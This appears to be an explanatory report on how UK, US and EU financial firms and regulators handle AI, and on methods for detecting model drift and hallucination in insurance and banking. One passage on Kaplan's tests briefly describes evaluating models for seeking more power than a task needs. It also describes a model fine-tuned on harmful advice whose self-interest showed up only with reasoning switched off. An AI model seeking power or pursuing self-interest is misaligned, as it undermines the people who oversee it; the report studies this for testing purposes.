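The most useful survey series comes from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered 118 firms, 75% of which used AI. Nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55% of the reported uses, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA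 survey on AI adoption* (2024). Only 2% of all reported uses were fully autonomous.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the next edition, published on October 26, 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75%. The questions and the mix of firms had both changed, so it is hard to say how much of the rise is real. Only 105 firms completed the full survey, and most of the detailed results come from them.

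Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The 2% in the 2024 survey was a share of uses, not firms, so the two figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% of firms used or planned to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. If firms describe their systems accurately, agents that pay claims by themselves are therefore still rare in UK finance.

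Outside providers supplied 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. The ten largest users accounted for 62% of the highly material systems, so the 53% mostly reflects a few big firms. For systems built in-house, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% did so for bought ones. For highly material bought systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. These offer weak protection against version drift, since Abraham and Bucknall found that model developers gave outsiders no way to verify which version was processing their requests.

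Firms also reported stronger controls before deployment than after. Human approval and supplier checks were common, but continuing monitoring and periodic review were much less common. Drift begins after deployment, so many firms have concentrated their checks on the period before it can occur. Firms named inaccurate output from generative AI, including hallucination, among their main risks. Neither law firm lists drift among the main concerns, which could mean that it is rare or that few firms are looking for it.

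### What self-reports cannot establish

A survey can overstate adoption if firms that use AI are more likely to answer. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 firms, half of which use AI. If 30% of the users reply but only 5% of the others, there will be 150 replies from users and 25 from non-users. AI users will then make up 86% of respondents. Real response rates probably differ less than this, but the results still describe only the firms that took part.

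When supervisors ask firms about errors, a firm that doesn't check for them can look better than one that does. Suppose two banks both get 2% of their refunds wrong. One audits 800 refunds and finds about 16 mistakes. The other audits none and truthfully answers that it knows of no problems. According to a global survey described in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, errors become harder to detect as firms automate more decisions. If that is right, reported problems could fall while actual errors rise.

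Supervisors nevertheless depend on these answers. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee, calls the survey a source of "crucial ongoing insight". The survey does give insight into adoption and suppliers, but to learn about wrong payments, supervisors would have to ask for audit results, including how many decisions each firm checked and how it chose them.

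Surveys of insurers have similar limits. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, found in 2022 that 88% of 193 car insurers used AI or machine learning, planned to, or were exploring it. In 2023, the same was true of 70% of 194 home insurers and 58% of 161 life insurers. A later survey found that 84% of 93 health insurers already used it. The first three figures include plans as well as use, so they are not directly comparable with the figure for health insurers. The EU's insurance supervisor reported in 2024 that half of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. None of these percentages measures how often the systems made mistakes.

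### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risks of AI, so the cover they offer is indirect evidence of those risks. In spring 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling businesses cover for AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The Financial Times reported that the policies would pay damages and legal costs if a customer sued the insured business over an AI tool that had performed worse than expected, such as a chatbot whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%.

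This kind of policy suits drift better than hallucination. A chatbot that invents 5% of its answers on the first day and still does so a year later is performing as expected, so the policy might not pay for the harm. The insurer also needs reliable, comparable measures of accuracy at the start and later, which gives the customer a reason to keep a fixed test set.

Other insurers have withdrawn cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several other kinds of liability cover. It would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI.

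Insurers may worry less about frequent errors than about errors at many firms at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

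The expected cost is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. Shared failures are plausible because the three largest providers of hosted models accounted for 54% of the relationships with such providers in the UK survey. The exclusions are therefore evidence that insurers find AI losses hard to predict, not that the losses are large.

### The April 2026 guidance for US banks

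In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software, and a footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

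A bank might handle a disputed card charge in four automated steps. A language model reads the customer's letter, a statistical model scores the dispute for fraud, a rule refunds small charges with low scores, and the language model writes the reply. Only the fraud model falls within the guidance. Its validators might still ask about mistakes in reading the letter, since the agencies treat the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. But the guidance does not cover an invented reason in the reply, or a rule fault like the VA's confusion of two kinds of hypertension.

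For the models it covers, the guidance keeps the main elements of validation. Experts examine whether the design makes sense, compare the model's output with what later happened, and monitor whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. This monitoring addresses data drift and concept drift, though label delay affects the comparison with outcomes. If performance has slipped, the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model. The same principles apply to a bought model, even if the supplier will not disclose the code.

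The agencies set no fixed schedule for validation, and they let a bank with an urgent need use a model before validating it if the bank takes extra care. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

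The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew several older documents, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring. It announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and "kill switches" during routine examinations.

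### The OCC's tiers

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", taken from an executive order, to refer to the technologies that the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term doesn't mean AI that surpasses people here. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed and approved it.

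The framework sorts uses of AI mainly by what could go wrong and how much the system can do without a person. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from. The table condenses the four tiers reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

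| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly autonomously; large effects that are hard to reverse | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision while a person monitors it | AI-assisted loan underwriting; messages an agent sends to customers; handling money-laundering alerts |
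| 3, moderate | Supports a decision; a person must approve; reversible | Summaries for internal credit memos; research assistance |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General staff questions; ordinary coding assistance |

The same language model could appear in all four tiers, depending on how it is used. It is probably in Tier 3 if it summarises a customer's dispute for a clerk who must approve the result, but it moves to Tier 1 if it can send the refund itself. The OCC similarly says that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

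This is a sensible way to allocate attention, but the lower tiers depend heavily on the person who approves the output. An invented income figure in a summary for a credit memo is a Tier 3 error, yet a lender who relies on it may approve a loan that the customer cannot repay. The OCC warns that approval must be more than "a nominal click" and that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to stop an action. How often such reviewers catch errors has to be measured separately. The tiers are also illustrative, with no scoring formula or fixed controls, so two examiners could classify the same system differently.

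### One-off validation, invented fees and remediation

According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a language model once, before launch, may not be enough when outputs vary from run to run, or when updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes alter the system's behaviour. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that the OCC encourages tests for hallucination and for different answers to similar prompts. It also suggests that contracts might require suppliers to give advance notice of material changes.

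The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. If a bank's model became slightly better at routine disputes and much worse at unusual ones, an average could hide the change, as with GPT-4's medical answers.

The framework treats hallucination as a problem of consumer law. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes a warning about hallucinations "concerning fees, rates, account status, or policies". If a chatbot tells a customer that an overdue account is up to date, the customer may skip a payment and incur a charge. The OCC suggests safeguards such as limiting what the system may state automatically and verifying high-stakes statements. For example, ordinary code could insert the account status.

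After what the OCC calls a "misfire", a bank may need to identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and have someone independent verify that it has put things right. This is harder for a hallucination than for a faulty rule, because the affected customers may have nothing in common that the bank can search for. The bank could still find invented fees by comparing every fee in its chat logs with the official price list in force at the time, but only if it had kept both. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends keeping enough evidence to reconstruct what a system did, including its inputs, tool calls and approvals.

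The framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Existing law still applies, so a bank that misstates a fee may be liable whether the statement came from a clerk, a rule or a model.

According to Crowell & Moring, since November 2, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can issue a formal "matter requiring attention" only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. An examiner who learns that a bank never retests its chatbot can still raise the concern, but may have no grounds for a formal demand if no violation has occurred and the possible loss to the bank is small. Customers who wrongly lose small sums could therefore remain exposed until the error is severe or clearly unlawful.

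Neither US document applies to insurers, which state regulators supervise. The Wisconsin bulletin that defines model drift is one of many state bulletins based on a 2023 template. In these bulletins, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for managing AI, including both generative and predictive systems.

### Other jurisdictions

The UK also relies on existing rules, but it holds senior managers personally accountable for following them. The FCA proposed no new AI rules when it published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The FCA expects firms to apply the Consumer Duty, which requires them to seek good outcomes for retail customers. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms had failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

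The FCA also says firms' duty to report major incidents must extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near-miss reports could reveal errors that firms catch in time, which seldom become public, but they would not give an error rate.

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, set prices or assess risks for individuals in life and health insurance, or decide eligibility for essential public benefits. Providers must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and must monitor the systems after sale. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

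The Act's categories also leave gaps. The insurer with the burst-pipe claim would probably fall outside the high-risk class, because property claims are not on the list. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not apply to a scheme like Robodebt, even though that scheme decided people's benefits.

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor has a guideline on model risk that takes effect in May 2027. It defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods, so a bank that replaces a statistical model with a machine-learning one stays under the same guideline. The guideline also applies to federally regulated insurers.

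### Whether generative systems need separate rules

One argument for keeping existing risk categories is that a customer loses the same $500 whether a rule, a statistical model or a language model caused the mistake. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS both harmed people without using a language model. Rules written for one technology can also become outdated quickly. Many firms prefer the current approach. At meetings with the Bank of England's supervisory arm in late 2025, banks and insurers saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Firms have an obvious reason to say this because they would have to pay for new rules, but they may still be right.

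However, the US position is not entirely consistent with this argument. The OCC says that consequences matter more than technology, but the April guidance applies to statistical fraud models and not to generative ones. A bank that replaced its statistical fraud model with a language model would therefore take the decision outside the guidance, even though the same customers and money were at stake. The November framework covers the new system only at banks that the OCC supervises, and only as considerations for examiners.

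American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models poorly and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful deployment. It objects to removing the old expectations without replacing them, because examiners will still ask how a bank controls its systems. It also notes that GAO had found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule, despite its label. Banks may therefore treat the new documents as more binding than they appear. The November framework has since given banks some idea of what examiners will ask.

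The UK dispute is partly about different systems. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* (2026) describes the Mills Review, an FCA report that said stronger powers could be needed over general-purpose chatbots that people consult about money. Many of these tools fall outside financial regulation, and users may have no formal recourse after bad advice. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers. This gap in regulation has little bearing on an insurer's claims system, because the insurer is already responsible for its decisions.

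For automated payments and records, the case for a narrow new rule is stronger than the case for a separate regime for generative AI. The strictness of controls should depend on the possible harm, but the choice of tests has to suit the technology. Validating a rule once can be enough if nobody changes it, but a bank that uses a hosted language model needs to retest it whenever the provider alters it. The bank can do this only if it learns of the change, and a small bank has little power to make a large provider tell it. A law requiring providers to announce material changes would solve that problem without making supervisors treat AI as a new category of risk.

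## How well monitoring methods detect drift and hallucination

An insurer that uses a hosted model has to detect changes to the model on its own unless the law makes providers announce them. It also has to watch for changes in its claims and in the correct answers, which no provider could announce, and for invented values in individual claims. Each problem has its own detection methods, and with all of them, missing fewer errors means raising more false alarms.

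### Monitoring the mix of cases

Banks often monitor credit models with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of applicants with the mix the model was built on. The bank sorts applicants into groups, for example by credit score. If e is a group's original share and a is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

An insurer can use the population stability index to check whether its mix of claims has changed. Suppose three types of claim made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total when the insurer tested its model, and now make up 40%, 30% and 30%. The first type adds −0.1 · ln(0.8), or 0.022, to the index, the second adds nothing, and the third adds 0.1 · ln(1.5), or 0.041. The total is about 0.06, below the customary alert level of 0.1.

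If the model gets 1% of the first two types wrong and 10% of the third, the shift still raises its overall error rate from 2.8% to 3.7%. An insurer with 50,000 claims would make 450 more errors each month without an alert. The usual alert level also doesn't account for sample size. With only 100 claims in ten groups, the index exceeds 0.1 by chance about a third of the time.

Banks use population stability measures because the results are available immediately, whereas a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether borrowers repay. But *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) warns that a credit model can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make borrowers less able to pay. If the model's inputs don't record this hardship, the change is pure concept drift, which can't be detected by monitoring inputs alone.

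### Monitoring audited errors

To detect concept drift, the insurer needs correct answers, for example from random audits. The cumulative-sum rule, which dates from 1954, updates a running total after every audit:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is 1 if the audited payment was wrong and 0 if it was right, and the alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a chosen level h. The standard k for detecting a rise in wrong payments from 1% to 2% is about 0.0144, which lies between the two rates. Each correct payment lowers the total by 0.0144, and each wrong one raises it by 0.9856. At a 1% error rate the total keeps falling back to zero, and at 2% it tends to climb. Because the total cannot go below zero, a long run of correct payments does not delay a later alarm.

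A lower alarm level detects the rise sooner but gives more false alarms. The table shows approximate averages, converted to months at 200 audits a month.

| Alarm level h | Audits between false alarms | Audits to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,200 (11 months) | 370 (1.8 months) |
| 4 | 5,300 (26 months) | 540 (2.7 months) |
| 5 | 11,600 (58 months) | 710 (3.5 months) |

In the earlier example, the doubling cost the insurer $200,000 a month, or $1,000 for each audit done before the alarm. Lowering h from 5 to 3 therefore saves about $340,000 each time the error rate doubles, but adds nearly one false alarm a year. If the rate doubles once every five years, the saving averages $68,000 a year. The lower level is then better unless investigating a false alarm costs more than about $78,000.

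The cumulative sum rule is a modest improvement on auditing in batches of 800. A batch test with a similar false alarm rate needs about 990 audits on average to detect the doubling, because it misses the change in one batch out of five. But the rule counts all errors alike, so it misses a rise in wrong refusals if overpayments fall by the same number.

The insurer has to know its old error rate to choose k. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need that rate. It keeps a list of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. The list therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

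Testing so many splits creates many chances of a false alarm, so ADWIN requires stronger evidence. With its usual formula and a 5% false-alarm setting, it would need more than 2,000 audits after the doubling, which would take most of a year. ADWIN is better suited to results that arrive in the thousands, such as whether staff corrected an extracted invoice.

### Detecting a changed model

The insurer can check for version drift by rerunning its fixed test set. The less the results vary when nothing has changed, the smaller the change the test can detect. Kaplan measured this variation by giving the same model every question twice. A change must be at least about 2.8 standard errors for a test to detect it 80% of the time.

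With 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, Kaplan could detect a shift as small as about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models with more mixed answers, the smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. The questions covered topics such as whether a model would seek more power than its task needs, but the formula also applies to invoices. If 2% of an insurer's test cases are right in one run and wrong in the other, the insurer needs about 1,600 cases to detect a one-point rise in errors.

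Even with a large test set, an insurer can miss a change in its model if it runs the tests under the wrong settings. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores on self-interest differed by about 1 point, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, they differed by 30 points. An insurer should therefore test its model with the reasoning setting its claims system uses, and test again before changing that setting.

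The letter "x" test that Chauvin and colleagues ran on live endpoints is much cheaper and needs no correct answers. It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest candidates for a one-token reply. These fluctuate, so the monitoring program collects a batch of replies at each of two times and averages each token's log probability within each batch. The test statistic is the average gap between the two batches:

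S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second batch. For example, if two tokens go from probabilities of 82% and 18% to 70% and 30%, their log probabilities change by 0.16 and 0.51, and S is about 0.33. To check whether chance could explain this, a program pools all the replies and repeatedly splits them at random into two batches. If fewer than, say, 5% of the random splits give an S at least as large, the program reports a change.

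To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by briefly training them on new data, deleting weights or adding random noise. The smallest changes came from a single training step. AUC, also called AUROC, is here the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
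| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the top two scores overlap widely, so the one-token test is not clearly more accurate than the algebra questions. Its advantage is that it costs about 2,400 times less.

The AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a customer will get, which depends on the threshold. Checking 189 endpoints every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about nine false alarms an hour. For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore required S to be above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. These requirements made the live monitor much less sensitive than the benchmark suggests.

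The test misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as an adjustment that makes replies shorter. It would probably also miss an intermittent fault like the early stage of Anthropic's routing problem, which affected 0.8% of requests. A batch of 24 replies would have about a one-in-six chance of including at least one affected reply, and one reply would barely move the average. Since S doesn't show whether the model has got worse, the researchers suggest using this cheap test to trigger fuller ones.

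### Detecting changes from text alone

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, so the reply varies even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model tends to widen the gap between them, and the reply then stops varying.

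The program sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies. It collects 50 reference replies to each of five prompts, then three new replies to each at every check. Three replies to one prompt are weak evidence that the model has changed, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will be the same one time in four even when it hasn't. This will happen for all five prompts at once in only about one in 1,000 checks.

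B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine small open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only rival reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 to reach 0.88. In a 23-day trial on live endpoints, the researchers counted a change only if the replies stayed different for at least four days, so an alarm under this rule would come at least four days late. One flagged change has independent confirmation, which is rare in this field. It matches the public changelog of the host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

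B3IT works best at temperature zero, but customers can't always choose that setting, as Han found with Claude Opus 5. The researchers tested it only on cheap endpoints and found usable prompts on 78% of them. An insurer that uses a leading model would have to test whether the method works on it.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, which uses the same prompts for every model instead of searching for special ones. Each check sends 800 short requests and converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The monitor compares these lists with those from the first check and adds up the evidence over successive checks. A switch to another model, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights were each detected at the next hourly check, but a cut in temperature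 from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

Leshin and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, which makes the quick detections hard to judge. One host, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware when the monitor raised an alarm. For another host, nearly every check produced an alarm. That host may have kept changing its system, or requests may have kept reaching different machines, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two.

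### Checking a value against its source

These methods all detect changes in a whole system, but an insurer also wants to know whether the amount on one claim is invented. The most direct check is to look for the amount in the document. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with ordinary code. The program searches the text for an exact match, then for a near match, and checks whether the value is next to the right label.

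Suppose the plumber's invoice lists $1,200 for labour and $640 for parts, with a total of $1,840. If the model returns $1,480 as the total, the program won't find that figure anywhere on the invoice. If it returns $1,200, the program will find the figure next to "Labour", and labour and parts won't add up to it. Răduță and colleagues work for a company that sells such a system, and the figures in their insurance example are illustrative. Their paper explains the method well but is not evidence of how often it works.

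*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a source check on answers about company accounts. The system splits an answer into single claims, finds the relevant passage or table cell for each, and recalculates any ratio or margin. It caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of its flags were correct. But it caught only 71.4% of wrong figures that were within 5% of the true value. For the $1,840 invoice, that range covers any wrong total between $1,748 and $1,932.

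In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts put 1,847 queries to the system and reported 27 hallucinations that it had missed. The true number is probably higher, because the analysts could only report the ones they noticed.

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of invented financial figures with human judgements on 50 samples. The detector missed 1.1% of overt inventions but 46.6% of cases where a figure had the wrong magnitude. It also wrongly flagged 13.0% of outputs that people had found free of overt inventions, mostly because correctly copied amounts such as "$5 million" triggered it.

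False alarms also depend on how well the software converts the page into text. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) searched scientific papers for the passages that a model had cited as evidence. At the strictest setting, the search failed to find 7.7% of them. Leaving out evidence from tables and figures reduced this to 1.4%, which suggests that many of the flags came from badly converted tables rather than invented passages. An invoice is mostly a table, so an insurer could expect similar false alarms. The check can also miss a wrong amount if the conversion misreads a 1 as a 7 and the model works from the converted text, because the amount will match that text.

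A quotation can also match the record without supporting the model's conclusion. A medical note that mentions bowel cancer may be describing the patient's mother. *VERGE* (2026), a system for finding symptoms in clinical notes, therefore follows the text match with a second check on which person and time the passage describes. It also checks negative findings. If a model reports that a policyholder has made no earlier claims, there is no quotation to look up, so a program that checks only quotations would let the statement through.

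Published detection rates for insurance claims files are very hard to find. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which applies language models to the medical records in these files, leaves wider validation to future work.

### Agreement among repeated answers

When there is no source to search, the insurer can ask the model the same question several times. A model that is guessing may give different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures this variation. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "3 April" and "April 3rd" count as one. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

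H = −Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ)

Suppose the plumber forgot to date the invoice and the insurer asks the model for the date ten times. The entropy of the answers is 2.3 if all ten dates differ, 0.6 if seven answers give one date and three give another, and zero if all ten are the same. The insurer would treat a high value as a sign that the model made up the date.

The method fails when the model returns the same wrong date every time. For example, it may always return the payment due date shown on the invoice. The entropy is then zero, as it would be if the model always returned the correct date. More repeats don't help much. If the model returns a particular wrong date 90% of the time, five answers will all give that date 59% of the time, compared with about once in 3,000 tries if the model returns it only 20% of the time.

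Guo and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares repeated answers. It caught 76.5% of hallucinated claims, and 69.4% of its flags were correct. Both figures are well below those for their own source check, but the comparison may favour their system because they designed it for financial documents. When they adapted SelfCheckGPT to financial text and gave it the same retrieved passages, it improved but was still at least 10 points behind on a combined score.

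Having copies of a model discuss an answer does not reliably reduce hallucination. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with groups of copies on three medical tasks. In one arrangement, a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of three copies supported. Hallucination clearly fell in 4 of the 36 comparisons, clearly rose in 8, and showed no clear change in the other 24. All four falls occurred with GPT-5.4-mini.

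Using a different model for the last step helped more. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer from Qwen3-32B's drafts, the share of claims that contradicted the medical references fell from 9.3% to 4.3%. GPT-5.4-mini is also a better model than Qwen3-32B, so the gain may have come from its ability rather than its independence.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the source and the output and decides whether the source supports the output. It can assess a reason written in free text, which a text search usually can't. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) extracts the reasoning from court decisions and checks legal references with code. It reports that free text is hard to check because a judge might hallucinate too.

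Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, tested how well language models detect errors in conversations about Korean financial documents. They planted one error in each of 404 conversations and included 404 correct conversations for comparison. GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the errors, and 87.7% of its flags were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 79.5%, and 91.2% of its flags were correct. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

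On a finer-grained version of the task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on similar planted errors correctly classified 86% of the hallucinated answers, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Some of this gain may come from learning how the researchers' software plants errors, so an insurer training a judge model would do better to use errors its own staff had found.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of error. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested a judge on questions about US company filings. The judge missed 6.8% of invented numbers but 46.8% of the hallucinations written in the style of an existing benchmark, which were longer and less like the correct answer. For several other types, two tables in the paper give different miss rates, so the ranking of error types is only rough. The paper also reports an improved judge with 95.6% accuracy, but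 that judge's instructions included the correct answer. The same accuracy can't be expected in a live claims system, where the correct answer isn't available.

Surprisingly, the judge missed large departures from the truth more often than small ones, whereas Guo and colleagues found near misses the hardest to detect. The two detectors work differently, and a language model may be more likely to accept a long, fluent answer than a program that compares numbers. An insurer could use both kinds of check, since each seems weak where the other is stronger.

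Finding errors without being told where to look is harder still. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in Chinese financial documents, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicted a table. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, found 57% of the errors that required this sort of reasoning to detect, but only 28% of its flags were correct. People found only 44%, but 85% of their flags were correct. GPT-4o is long out of date. It also generated the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

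The instructions to the judge can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026), a judge checked medical notes against 100 conversations between doctors and patients. When told to count anything not explicitly said as a hallucination, the judge flagged 35.2% of the statements on average, while human reviewers flagged 10.4%. Many of the extra flags were reasonable inferences, such as a likely ulcer in a patient with burning stomach pain who took ibuprofen every day. When told to allow such inferences and given a medical reference source to consult, the judge flagged 9.1%. That average is close to the reviewers', but the judge and the reviewers may not have flagged the same statements.

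A claims judge needs a stricter rule for some fields than for others. An adjuster may reasonably infer from a photograph and a repair bill that a pipe burst suddenly, but nobody should infer a bank account number.

### What a flag is worth

Most of these tests contain far more hallucinations than an insurer would normally see. In Cho and colleagues' test, half the conversations contained an error, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 11% of the correct ones. If 200 of an insurer's 10,000 outputs contained a hallucination, a judge with the same rates would catch 155 of them, miss 45, and wrongly flag about 1,070 correct outputs. Only one flag in eight would be right, compared with seven in eight in the test.

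The same judge's flags would be right much more often in a less reliable system. Cho and colleagues estimate that 21.9% of the answers from one deployed Korean financial service were hallucinations, counting wrongful refusals to answer. At that rate, two thirds of the judge's flags would be right. An insurer therefore has to estimate its own hallucination rate from audits before it can predict how many of a detector's flags will be false alarms.

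## How well checks, human review and reversal limit the damage

A flag on a doubtful claim limits the damage only if something then stops the payment. Before paying the $1,340 it owes for the burst pipe, the insurer can test the model, check the proposed payment with ordinary code and ask a person to approve it. Afterwards, it can look for mistakes and try to undo them. An error that gets past one control will often get past the next, unless the next uses different information.

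### Checks before a new model goes live

The easiest control is to request a dated version of the model instead of a general name. This prevents most version drift, as long as the provider doesn't change that version. It does not address changes in the claims or the policy, and the insurer will have to move to a new version when the provider eventually withdraws the old one.

Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for that move. The insurer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable rules for the model's output. It then groups its test cases by what could go wrong, runs each case several times and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and, if any fall short, blocks the new version until somebody has reviewed the failures. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code and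 follow the required format every time. An insurer might have separate groups for photographed invoices, missing dates and slow leaks. A single overall score could hide new errors on leaks if the model also got better at reading clean invoices.

Nobody yet knows how many bad updates such a gate would stop. Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on 25 prompts and acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Small tests let bad models through and block good ones. A model that breaks the format 5% of the time would still pass all 25 cases 28% of the time. If the gate required a pass rate above 95% on 100 cases, it would have about a 37% chance of blocking a model whose true pass rate is 96%. A gate also can't hold back an update that the provider makes without notice. The insurer can rerun the tests every day and switch to staff or another model if they fail, but by then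 the altered model will have decided some claims.

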